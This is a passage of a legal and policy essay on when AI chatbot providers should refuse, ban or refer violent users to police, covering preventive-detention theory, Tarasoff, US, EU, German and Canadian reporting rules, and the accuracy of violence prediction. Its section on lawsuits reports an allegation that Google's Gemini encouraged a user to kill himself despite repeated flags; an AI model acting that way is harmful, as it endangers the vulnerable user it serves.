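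Under Ferzan's scheme, a court would have to find that a person intended to commit a crime, had done something to further it and still planned to go through with it. An agency could then supervise the person, perhaps by restricting where they go or what they own, until they gave up the plan. Duff also allows coercion once someone has embarked on a crime, and much of his disagreement with Ferzan is about how early that happens.

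Ferzan argues against simply making the early steps a crime, as Britain has done for terrorism. She says such steps often deserve little punishment, so long sentences for them distort the criminal law. The harder problem for her argument is proving intention. A person gives up his right only if he really intends the crime, and in *Valle* the jury and several judges disagreed about whether the defendant did. If the court is wrong about a person's intention, it restrains someone who still has that right.

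Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, asks how sure a court should be before it restrains someone. A wrongful conviction also lets the real criminal go free, whereas a wrongful restraint may not, because there may have been no plot. And if a court wrongly releases someone who is planning a murder, the victim may die. These are both reasons to require only clear and convincing evidence, a lower standard than the one for convictions. Ferzan still leans, tentatively, towards proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the state has far more resources than the person it accuses and tends to overreact when people are frightened.

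### More restraint needs more danger

Christopher Slobogin, another American law professor, puts more weight on how dangerous a person is than on what rights that person has given up. His *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011) sets out a risk-proportionality principle, which requires the state to prove that the likelihood and gravity of the harm match the severity and length of the restraint it wants to impose.

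Drawing on a survey of federal judges, he takes reasonable suspicion to mean roughly a 20 to 30 per cent chance that someone is about to commit a crime. He reads the cases as allowing the police to hold a person in the street on that basis for no more than 20 minutes. He suggests requiring a probability of about 50 per cent before the state may confine anyone preventively, and a higher one as the confinement goes on. If the police stop 100 people for 20 minutes each, and each has a 25 per cent chance of being about to offend, the roughly 75 who were not going to offend lose 25 hours between them. If the state confines 100 people for a month at 50 per cent, roughly 50 people who would not have offended lose a month each.

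Slobogin argues that the state may restrain a dangerous person only if that person has committed a crime or done something that makes one imminent. Otherwise the state could act against people for their age, poverty or illness, which they can do little or nothing about. The state must also use the least drastic means available. It may not lock someone up if an ankle monitor would be enough, and it must offer treatment if that would shorten the person's confinement.

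A sliding scale of this kind depends on its estimates, which legislators can make meaningless. Slobogin's example is the Texas death penalty statute, which requires jurors to decide whether they are sure beyond reasonable doubt that there is "a probability" of further violence. Even a small chance could meet that test, because jurors can be completely sure that it exists. The scale also counts gravity, so the worse the imagined crime, the weaker the evidence that will seem sufficient. A 1 per cent chance that someone will bomb a stadium might appear to justify detaining 100 people, 99 of whom would never do it. Slobogin's insistence on risky conduct would protect some of them, but only if officials applied it strictly when they were most afraid.

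### What American courts have required

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that lets federal judges keep a defendant in custody before trial to protect other people. Prosecutors alleged that Anthony Salerno was the boss of the Genovese crime family and had taken part in two murder conspiracies. The Court held, by six votes to three, that detaining dangerous defendants before trial was regulation, not punishment. Michael Louis Corrado examines this distinction in his work on preventive detention.

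The judges relied on the statute's safeguards as well as that label. The ruling would be alarming if they had relied on the label alone. The statute applies only to people already arrested for certain serious offences. The government must show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep others reasonably safe. The defendant has a lawyer, can give evidence and question witnesses, and can appeal immediately. The judge must give written reasons.

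Critics think this is still too little. Albert Alschuler had argued in *Preventative Pretrial Detention and the Failure of Interest-Balancing Approaches to Due Process* (1986) that even a very important public interest cannot justify detaining someone without significant proof that they have done wrong or cannot control themselves. Ferzan objects that judges may treat the charge itself as evidence that the defendant will offend again. Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants*, compares defendants with equally dangerous people who face no charge, and finds no clear constitutional difference between them. If the state may not detain people who face no charge, it needs to explain why being charged makes detention permissible.

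*Addington v. Texas* (1979) made the same standard the minimum for psychiatric commitment. Police had arrested a man for threatening his mother, and she asked a court to commit him. The Supreme Court thought the ordinary civil standard too low, because he stood to lose much more from a mistake than the state did. But it declined to require proof beyond reasonable doubt, reasoning that psychiatry is too uncertain to provide it and that a sick man suffers if a court wrongly refuses him treatment.

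To commit someone outside the criminal system, the state usually has to show more than that they are dangerous. Kansas sought to confine Leroy Hendricks, who had repeatedly molested children, as he neared the end of his prison sentence. He admitted that he could not control his urges under stress and said that only his death would guarantee he never did it again. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed the confinement 5–4, but only because the law required a mental abnormality or personality disorder as well as dangerousness. In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the Court added that the state must prove the person has serious difficulty controlling their behaviour.

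Slobogin's reason for the extra condition is that the state should use measures outside the criminal law only when the threat of punishment cannot influence someone. His earlier work, *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003), develops this test of "undeterrability". The test would cover a man experiencing psychosis and perhaps some people with extreme impulse-control problems.

The man at stage C doesn't fit any of these cases. He faces no charge, so a judge cannot refuse him bail, and nothing he has written suggests a mental illness or a loss of self-control. He falls into the gap that Ferzan describes. But in many American states a court could order him to surrender his guns temporarily, which would restrict him far less than detention.

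### Preventive detention inside the criminal justice system

Governments can avoid the limits on preventive detention by calling it punishment. Robinson (2001), in *Punishing Dangerousness*, warned that American criminal justice was moving in this direction. He argued that using prison sentences to prevent crime corrupts the justice system and works poorly and at great expense, though he did not object to the goal itself. A judge who sentences a man to 25 years for a minor theft because of his record is predicting that he will offend again. Since the sentence is officially a punishment, nobody has to check in year ten whether the prediction still holds.

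Robinson would rather the state detained dangerous people openly, under a system separate from the criminal one. But a separate system might lack the protections of a criminal trial, and legislators could find it convenient for that reason. Slobogin prefers to keep prevention within the criminal system, where courts would first convict a person and experts would then decide how long to hold them, with regular reviews.

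England tried something similar, and it went badly. Parliament created imprisonment for public protection in 2003, and courts began using it in 2005. A judge set a minimum term for the crime, and the prisoner then stayed in prison until the Parole Board was satisfied that the public no longer needed protection from him. The government expected the sentence to add about 900 people to the prison population, but courts imposed it more than 8,000 times, partly because the original law told judges to assume that many offenders with previous convictions were dangerous unless that assumption was unreasonable.

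Many minimum terms were shorter than two years, but prisoners often served far longer. One man received a minimum of ten months for setting fire to a mattress in his cell and spent 11 years in prison. Prisoners usually had to complete courses to persuade the Parole Board that they were safe, but prisons had far too few places. In *James, Wells and Lee v. United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that the state had detained three men arbitrarily while they waited for these courses. Parliament abolished the sentence that year, for new cases only, because it was unjust and the prisons could not cope with it. More than 2,000 people were still in prison under it in 2025.

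Slobogin could fairly say that the scheme broke his rules, since it presumed danger and failed to provide treatment. The scheme did have reviews, but they did little good when the prisoner had to prove that he was safe and had no way to do it. A provider could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by leaving a warning flag on an account until the user proved that he was harmless.

### Judging a man by people like him

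In the 1970s, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used a puzzle to question whether proof is just a matter of probability. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 bought tickets. The organiser picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price. The usual standard in a civil case is that the claim is more likely true than not, and it is more likely than not that this spectator climbed the fence. Yet most people think the spectator should win. A common explanation is that the evidence would be exactly the same if he had paid.

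Risk assessment raises the same worry about fairness. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a widely used questionnaire, scores offenders on 12 items, including their age at the time of the offence and whether they misbehaved at primary school. It then gives the reoffending rate of people with similar scores. A man of 40 cannot change how he behaved at eight, and he may reasonably object that the state is confining him for what other people did.

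Slobogin summarises a version of this objection by the legal scholar Denise Meyerson, who argues that a finding of guilt concerns the individual in a way that a risk score does not. He replies that a psychiatrist's opinion also rests on experience with other patients, and that juries routinely guess at defendants' states of mind. He thinks that if courts may impose long sentences based on such guesses, it is hard to reject preventive confinement as too unreliable. He would require the state to rely on statistical estimates where they exist, because they are more accurate than clinical opinion. The person the state wants to confine could respond with a clinician's individual assessment.

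Slobogin is right that nobody can predict behaviour without generalising from other people. But it matters whether the generalisation is about something a person can avoid, such as writing that he has bought a gun and will go on Friday, or something he cannot, such as being a young man. What he writes also depends at least partly on his state of mind, since he would be less likely to write it if he had no grievance or plan. In this respect, his words are more like the testimony of a witness who saw the spectator climb the fence than the count of unsold tickets.

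The man's own messages don't remove the statistical problem altogether. To predict a shooting from them, a reviewer has to assume something about how often people who write such things carry them out, and most may not. His words give him less reason to complain that the provider judged him by his group, but they don't make the prediction accurate. The provider is also still judging him partly by his group if its classifier raises his score because of his sex, his dialect or a diagnosis he once mentioned. Leaving such features out may make the classifier less accurate, but for a referral that loss is worth accepting.

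### Which limits apply to a provider

The constitutional rules in *Salerno* and *Addington* bind only governments, so a private company can refuse a request or close an account without meeting them. The reasons behind those rules apply to some of the company's choices more than others.

Refusal needs the least justification. Ferzan compares everyday prevention to putting the cookie jar where little Johnnie can't reach it. Nobody has to decide whether Johnnie was going to take a cookie, and if he wasn't, he loses very little. She adds that "I wasn't going to" is a weaker complaint than "I didn't". The model takes a similar precaution when it declines to find the woman's workplace at stage B, so it shouldn't need clear and convincing evidence first. It should still withhold as little as it can, because some people who ask such questions have a good reason.

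An account ban is harder to justify as prevention than it looks. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's account had been closed for months before the killings. If the provider bans the man at stage C and does nothing else, he still has whatever gun he had before, and he has lost a model that was urging him to give it up. Robinson's complaint about disguised punishment applies in reverse, since the company would be penalising him for breaking its rules and calling it public safety.

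The principles of necessity, least restrictive means and proportionality also apply to referrals. The provider should ask whether a milder step would work, and it should have stronger evidence than it needs for a refusal. It should also consider what the police are likely to do. A visit from an officer who asks questions is similar to the brief stop that Slobogin would allow at 20 to 30 per cent, but an armed raid is much more intrusive. The provider can't control which happens, but it can avoid overstating the evidence.

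Most of the procedural protections do not carry over to the provider. It cannot hold a hearing before it calls the police, because telling the man at stage C could lead him to hide the gun or act before Friday. He has no lawyer and cannot question the reviewer. He may be able to appeal a ban, but an appeal cannot undo the disclosure to the police. Courts can provide these protections later, if the case reaches them.

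A provider can compensate for some of this. It could ask a second reviewer to make the best case that the man is harmless. It could send the police the surrounding conversation, including the model's replies, and tell them what it does not know. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained that the model's replies had been left out. The provider could also keep a record of its reasons and tell the user about the referral once that is safe. These steps would catch some mistakes and make others easier to correct, though they would not amount to a fair trial.

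At stage A, Duff, Ferzan and Slobogin would all forbid the state to restrain the man. He has expressed rage but done nothing to further a crime, and as far as anyone knows he has never hurt her. The provider should presume him harmless too, though the model can still tell him that his anger sounds frightening.

His question at stage B could be a step in a plan, which is the kind of act Ferzan requires, but the assistant can still only guess what he intends. Refusing to answer deals with the immediate danger, which would come from the assistant's answer. A referral would therefore be unnecessary, and the evidence is too weak to justify one.

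By stage C, refusal and warnings may no longer be enough, because neither can take a gun away from him. If he bought it to kill her, then on Ferzan's account he has no right to complain when someone stops him, and Duff might well agree that he has embarked on a crime. If he invented the gun, he keeps that right, since he lied only to a machine and never threatened the woman herself. The provider cannot tell which is true, but the police can find out, and their check would do far less harm than waiting could do to her. The case for referring him is good, provided the aim is to have someone check and not to have him locked up on the evidence of the chat. If the police find no gun and no sign of a plan, the provider should remove the flag from his account without waiting for him to prove that he is safe.

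## Who must, and who may, tell the police about a planned crime

A provider that wants someone to check on the man at stage C has to know whether the law requires, allows or restricts telling the police. In England and the United States, a person who learns that someone is planning a crime usually has no duty to report it. English law makes an exception for terrorism, and a person who withholds information that could help prevent an attack can go to prison for up to ten years. The best-known American exception concerns therapists, and some lawyers want courts to extend it to AI companies.

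### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he was going to kill a woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist decided that Poddar needed to be in hospital and told the campus police. Officers picked Poddar up, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The head of the psychiatry department then told his staff to take no further steps to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October, soon after her return.

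Tarasoff's parents sued. American law usually requires someone to control another person's behaviour, or protect that person's victims, only if they have a special relationship with that person or the victim. In 1974 the California Supreme Court found such a relationship between therapist and patient, and held that the therapists had a duty to warn Tarasoff. The court reheard the case and, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), replaced the duty to warn with a duty to take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the facts, a therapist might do this by warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The duty begins once the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone.

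The change matters because the therapists in this case did call the police. The officers spoke to a man who seemed reasonable, and they believed him. If a provider refers the man at stage C to the police, they could believe him too, and his former partner would be no safer unless somebody also warned her.

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had in fact predicted violence. He thought psychiatric predictions were too unreliable to hold anyone liable for failing to predict violence. Justice William Clark dissented, partly because he expected the ruling to make patients confide less and therapists commit more of them to hospitals.

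Later courts disagreed about how clearly a therapist must be able to identify the victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had not threatened an identifiable child. In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), a psychiatric patient had killed his former girlfriend and her son without ever naming them as targets. Washington's highest court held that a therapist's duty can extend to anyone the patient might foreseeably harm.

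California's legislature adopted a narrow version of this duty in 1985. Under section 43.92 of the state's Civil Code, a therapist is liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. An amendment that took effect in 2013 removed the word "warn" and left a duty to protect. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), by the law professor Anat Lior, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it and four that do neither.

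A California therapist who heard the man's words at stage C would probably have to act. The woman is identifiable, and his rage, the gun and the date together look like a serious threat, though he never says he will shoot her. The statute doesn't require the violence to be imminent, so the therapist could not wait just because the man had said next month instead of Friday. At stages A and B, the man has not made a threat that would trigger the duty.

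### Should AI companies owe the same duty?

Lior (2026) argues in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* that AI companies should owe a limited duty to act on threats from their users. In her view, the therapists in *Tarasoff* had a duty because they had special knowledge of a danger and could do something about it, and an AI company can be in the same position once its software has flagged a user. She proposes that the duty arise only after an automated system has flagged someone's behaviour and people have reviewed it. It could initially cover only the most serious and credible threats. The company might meet it by restricting the account, contacting someone the user had named or telling the police.

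She also sees a practical advantage for the courts. Many claims against AI companies rely on product liability, so judges have to decide whether a chatbot is a product and whether it was defective. In a negligence claim of this kind, they would instead ask what the company knew about a danger and whether it responded reasonably.

Lior is less convincing when she suggests that a duty to report is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, because only therapists would have to break a professional duty of confidentiality. That difference shows only that companies have more legal freedom to disclose. Users may have as much to lose as patients do, and the law's failure to protect what they confide is a poor reason to tell the police about it.

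Lior herself raises most of the objections. Even trained clinicians struggle to predict violence, and a company's reviewers are not clinicians. A therapist sees dozens of patients, whereas an AI company has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom use violent language without meaning it. Some users never name a target, so it may be unclear whom the company should protect. A broad duty could also lead companies to monitor users more closely and give governments access to sensitive conversations.

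If a company owes nothing until someone has reviewed a flagged chat, it could also reduce its legal risk by employing fewer reviewers. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness, and they might, but her own trigger would make that difficult because the duty begins only after a review. Courts could instead ask what the company should have known, as the *Tarasoff* majority did. They would then face Mosk's objection that people should not be liable for failing to make predictions that nobody makes well.

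Her proposal works best where staff have already read the messages and argued about what to do, because a court can then ask whether the company's decision was reasonable given what its reviewers knew.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI and Google

The Tumbler Ridge litigation may test this. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September 2026 over its failure to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). Victims' families had also sued. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that staff recommended notifying law enforcement and the company's leaders overruled them. If the allegation is true, the case closely fits Lior's trigger.

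The province would still have to persuade the court that OpenAI owed the victims a duty, since a company's relationship with one of its millions of users is much less close than a therapist's with a patient. It would also have to show that a referral would probably have prevented the attack, which took place about eight months after OpenAI banned the account. The province could cite the alleged disagreement among staff as evidence that the company knew of the danger, and OpenAI could cite it as evidence that informed people could reach different conclusions about that danger.

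Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the provincial attorney general's complaint that the company would not give the province the shooter's conversations. Outsiders can't judge how alarming the conversations were without seeing them. The suit is at an early stage, and the province's account of what happened inside OpenAI is still an allegation.

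In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed on 4 March 2026, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot formed a romantic relationship with his son Jonathan and encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted it. Lior thinks so many flags could be enough to support a duty to protect Jonathan. Under her narrower proposal, they would be enough only if somebody at Google had also reviewed them.

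The case is a less direct test of any duty to protect other people, because the son who died was the user and his father blames the chatbot for encouraging him.

### What American law lets a provider disclose

A provider with no duty to report must still check whether the law allows it to. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from revealing the contents of those messages. Under an emergency exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), a provider may, but does not have to, give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception covers danger to any person, so the provider need not know who the victim is.

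Congress loosened this test in 2002. The 2001 version required a reasonable belief in an immediate danger. The amended version requires a good-faith belief instead and drops the word "immediate", although the emergency must still be one that cannot wait.

The exception allows disclosure to a government body but not to a potential victim, and the Act treats the meaning of a message as part of its contents. If the Act covers AI chats, a provider could tell the police what the man wrote at stage C but, unless another exception applied, could not legally tell his former partner, even though such a warning might have saved Tarasoff. Consent is another exception, so an alert to a friend is easier to justify if the user agreed to it in advance. The Act also counts only American bodies as government bodies, so a company would need another legal route to send a Canadian user's messages directly to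 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

It is unclear whether the Act covers AI chats. Cheon and colleagues leave the question open and use the emergency exception only as a benchmark for good practice. Someone who writes to ChatGPT is writing to the company's own system, whereas an email company carries messages between other people. If that makes the AI company the intended recipient, it can consent to disclosure itself. The Act also protects material that customers send to a company for storage or processing, which seems closer to a chat history. But that protection applies only if the company is not authorised to use the material for other purposes, and many AI companies train models on chats.

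If the Act doesn't apply, the provider is freer to report the user and to warn the woman, and the user has less protection. The main limits on the provider would be its own privacy promises and general consumer and privacy law.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, allows a doctor or hospital to disclose a patient's information if they believe in good faith that this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to a person or the public. They may tell anyone reasonably able to help, including the target. HIPAA covers health providers, insurers and their contractors, so it normally doesn't apply to someone confiding in a general-purpose chatbot. It is still a useful comparison because it permits a doctor to give a warning that the Stored Communications Act might forbid.

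Cheon and colleagues compared these two tests with California's rules for therapists. All three require serious harm and a judgement based on facts or good faith, but only California's rules require an identifiable victim. They therefore treat serious harm as essential to any referral. They would normally also require the harm to be imminent and the target identifiable, with a narrow exception for a user who has clearly made preparations but not revealed a date or a victim. This exception is sensible because a man who has assembled weapons and written a plan may be more dangerous than one who angrily says "tonight".

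### The trouble with making companies look

A law passed by Congress requiring providers to scan chats for threats and report what they find might violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment doesn't restrain private companies, so a provider that scans chats for its own reasons can generally pass what it finds to the police without a warrant. But if the government makes the company search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and apply the amendment to its searches. The police normally need a warrant based on probable cause to read someone's private messages, and no judge could properly issue one covering every user.

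In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways gave their workers under federal regulations. It included tests that the regulations allowed but did not require, because the government had strongly encouraged them and wanted access to the results. The Court upheld the tests, since their purpose was to prevent accidents rather than to prosecute workers.

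That defence would be harder to make for a scanning law whose purpose was to inform the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to push the women into treatment. The Court held that the tests were unreasonable searches unless the patients had consented, because the immediate purpose was to produce evidence for law enforcement.

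A user who challenged a scanning law would first have to show that he could reasonably expect his chats to be private, and terms of service that mention human review would weaken his case. But if he won, a court might exclude the chat and much of the evidence that the police found because of it. The law could make it harder to convict the few users who had been planning a killing. A duty to report threats that staff have already found would carry less of this risk. Congress took that approach with child abuse images, which companies must report when they know of them but need not search for.

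State laws on companion chatbots have mostly dealt with the risk of suicide. California's SB 243 and New York's AI companion law require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, including directing them to crisis services. Neither law requires operators to tell the police that a user has threatened someone else.

Some prosecutors want companies to do more voluntarily. On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The 21 prosecutors who signed the letters asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They also want a chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" when a user combines an interest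 in guns with violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in it even if the user then calls the conversation role play.

The appeal has no legal force. The option of a crisis team is useful because some users need help more than a visit from armed police. But a rule that ignores every later claim of role play would treat novelists the same as people who are lying, so it is better suited to deciding when to withhold help than whom to report.

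### Duties to report in Germany and the European Union

Section 138 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence to stay silent about certain planned crimes, including murder, robbery and some kinds of arson. The duty to report applies to anyone who credibly learns of the plan while there is still time to prevent it. They can tell either the authorities or the person under threat, and can face up to five years in prison if they tell neither. Someone who prevents the crime in another way isn't punished. Doctors and lawyers are partly exempt for what people confide in them, but the exemption doesn't cover planned murders.

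American law is very different. American prosecutors had to allege that James Cody Bryant joined a conspiracy in order to charge her over the Tumbler Ridge attack. Under section 138, a person who merely knew of such a plan and didn't report it would have committed a crime.

The section is hard to apply to an AI company because German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies. The duty would fall on the reviewer who read the chat. A classifier's flag would not be enough, because no person would yet have learned of the plan. A reviewer in Germany who believed what the man said at stage C would take a serious legal risk by doing nothing. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a reviewer in California. The section covers only real plans, so a reviewer who read messages like Gilberto Valle's and reported nothing would not have violated it if the messages were fantasy.

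Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act applies directly to companies. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The duty also covers a crime that is only "likely to take place". The threat doesn't have to be imminent or the victim identifiable, and suspicion is a low standard. A strict reader could apply the article to the man's question about his former partner's workplace at stage B, when there are still many innocent explanations.

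The Act also rules out any general obligation to monitor what users store (Article 8), and according to a recital (an explanatory note that helps courts interpret the law), Article 18 gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. The duty therefore depends on what a company happens to find out, which again gives it some reason not to look.

Whether Article 18 covers chatbots depends on whether they count as hosting, which the Act defines as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A service that keeps chat histories and uploaded files for its users does something close to this. But users mainly want an answer, which the model writes, and the company stores their words partly as a by-product of producing it. The argument that Article 18 covers saved chats seems stronger, but a company could reasonably dispute it.

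### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government has chosen to make companies explain their reporting practices before deciding whether to make them report. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) sets out what a chatbot company would have to do when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm himself or someone else. If the user expresses an intention to do something that could cause death or serious bodily harm, section 51 would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct him to suitable crisis services that are open at that moment and can connect him with a person. Section 52 would require the company to take any further measures that regulations set for these situations.

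Section 51 doesn't require the company to be confident that the user is serious, which is reasonable because a mistaken interruption does little harm. But at stage C, if the model is already persuading the man to give the gun to a friend, suddenly switching to a list of phone numbers may end a conversation that was helping. The company would do better to have the model continue the conversation after showing him where to get help, which the wording seems to allow.

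Each company must also submit a digital safety plan to a new Digital Safety Commission and publish a version of it. Section 58(1)(f) requires the plan to describe the "criteria and processes, if any" that the company uses to decide whether to tell the police about a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The words "if any" mean that a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. Section 58(1)(g) requires the plan to state the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances.

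The published version would have to leave out the circumstances of each notification and may leave out confidential commercial or technical information, which a company might argue includes its detailed thresholds. The bill also doesn't specifically require a company to report how its referrals turned out, so it might not fill the gap in OpenAI's published figures.

After consulting the police and the federal privacy commissioner, the Commission must issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. Section 17 sets the threshold at "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of death or serious injury. This is very low because it requires only a suspicion of a risk, and a cautious company might think stage B already met it. The guidelines would not be binding, but companies would have good reason to follow a regulator that can fine them for other failings. The government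 must have the law reviewed within three years of its taking effect. The report, due within a year of the review's end, must recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

British Columbia wanted a compulsory duty from the start. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it lacked a requirement to report violent content to the police (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September she asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

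The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, prefers the bill's approach, because he thinks compulsory reporting would undermine privacy and encourage companies to spy on their users. But he objects to the bill's scope. It covers any sufficiently large chatbot capable of simulating a sustained human relationship, even if it wasn't designed to, so he expects ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to qualify.

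Other critics think the bill already goes too far. JCCF's *The Safe Social Media Act* (2026), a report from a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that a company cannot identify every dangerous conversation without examining all of them, and that the police may receive private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* adds that the "crises intervention services" in section 51 might include the RCMP.

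The objection about section 51 rests on a misreading of the bill, which requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service, not to send his conversation there. The objection about scrutiny is stronger. Under section 12, companies need not search for harmful content, but the bill's definition of that term may not cover everything section 51 does. A chatbot has to process every message to reply, so it can respond to a threat without staff reading the chat. The greater danger to privacy comes if the company then keeps a record of the threat or forwards it. In Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the constitutional rights involved.

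The bill is not yet law. On 5 December 2026 it was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister responsible has said he is open to changes, but his party has a majority and can reject any it dislikes. Publishing the criteria is a good first step, because legislators need to know how companies now decide whether to refer a case before they can sensibly make referral compulsory. An amendment requiring companies to report any outcomes the police share with them would make the later review much more useful.

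### The rules compared

At stage C, a therapist in California would probably have a duty to act, while an American AI company could usually choose whether to act. Under the Canadian bill, the company would have to interrupt the man if his words counted as expressing an intention to kill, but it could still decide whether to call the police.

| Rule | Trigger | Certainty | Imminence | Victim | Recipient |
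|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code 43.92 (therapist must act) | Patient communicates a threat of physical violence | The threat must be serious | Not required | Reasonably identifiable | Victim and police |
| HIPAA (health provider may disclose) | Serious threat to health or safety | Good-faith belief | Required | Any person or the public | Anyone reasonably able to prevent the harm, including the target |
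| Stored Communications Act (provider may disclose, if the Act applies) | Danger of death or serious physical injury | Good-faith belief | An emergency that cannot wait | Any person | American government bodies |
| German Criminal Code, section 138 (individual must report) | Plan for murder or another listed crime | Credible knowledge | There must still be time to prevent it | No named victim needed | Authorities or the person under threat |
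| Digital Services Act, Article 18 (hosting service must report) | Crime involving a threat to life or safety | Suspicion | Not required | Any person | Police or judicial authorities |
| Bill C-34, section 51 (chatbot must interrupt) | User expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure | The expression is enough | Not required | Any individual, including the user | Nobody; the chatbot directs the user to crisis services |
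| Bill C-34, section 17 (guidelines on when a company should report) | Risk of death or serious bodily harm | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk | Left to the guidelines | Another individual | RCMP |

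## How well violence can be predicted, and how sure one must be before acting

Every reporting rule, from California's duty on therapists to Canada's planned guidelines, depends on someone judging how likely a person is to do harm. Psychiatrists, parole boards and schools have made such judgements for decades, and researchers have followed up enough of the people assessed to measure how often the judgements were right. Most of those assessors could interview the person and read his records, while an AI provider usually has only what he typed.

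### Clinicians and questionnaires

In 1993 Charles Lidz, Edward Mulvey and William Gardner published one of the best-known tests of unaided clinical judgement. They paired each of 357 psychiatric emergency patients whom clinicians thought likely to be violent with a similar patient who had caused no such concern, and followed both groups for six months. Of the patients who had worried the clinicians, 53 per cent were violent, compared with 36 per cent of the others. The clinicians' predictions were better than chance for men but not for women.

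Many hospitals and courts now use structured tools to assess risk. Some add up a score from fixed risk factors, as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide does. Others give a clinician a list of factors to consider before rating the person as low, moderate or high risk. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of nine tools, covering 24,847 people in 13 countries. The tools designed to predict violence gave a moderate or high rating to 92 per cent of the people who went on to be violent, but also to 64 per cent of those who did not.

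The median positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who became violent, was 41 per cent. That is only a modest improvement on flagging everybody, which would have been right 32 per cent of the time in the typical sample. Low ratings were more reliable, since 91 per cent of the people who received one stayed non-violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools can help screen out people who are probably safe, but that nobody should decide on detention or release from a score alone.

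Later research has not found much better accuracy. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. These studies usually measure accuracy as the chance that a person who later becomes violent had a higher risk score than a person who doesn't. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. The tools with enough good data to pool achieved between 0.64 and 0.72. The reviewers rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias. Only nine studies reported both how often a tool flagged people who did not become violent and how often it missed people who did, which someone deciding whether to detain a patient needs to know.

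There may be a limit to how accurately violence can be predicted. Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, points out that violence may be partly random even for one individual, so that if the same months happened again, different patients would attack. He also cites reviews suggesting that, contrary to what many clinicians believe, short-term forecasts are no more accurate than long-term ones once researchers allow for how common violence is in each period. If the reviews are right, a provider has good reason to act quickly when violence seems imminent, but little reason to be more confident that it will happen.

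### Why rare acts are harder to predict

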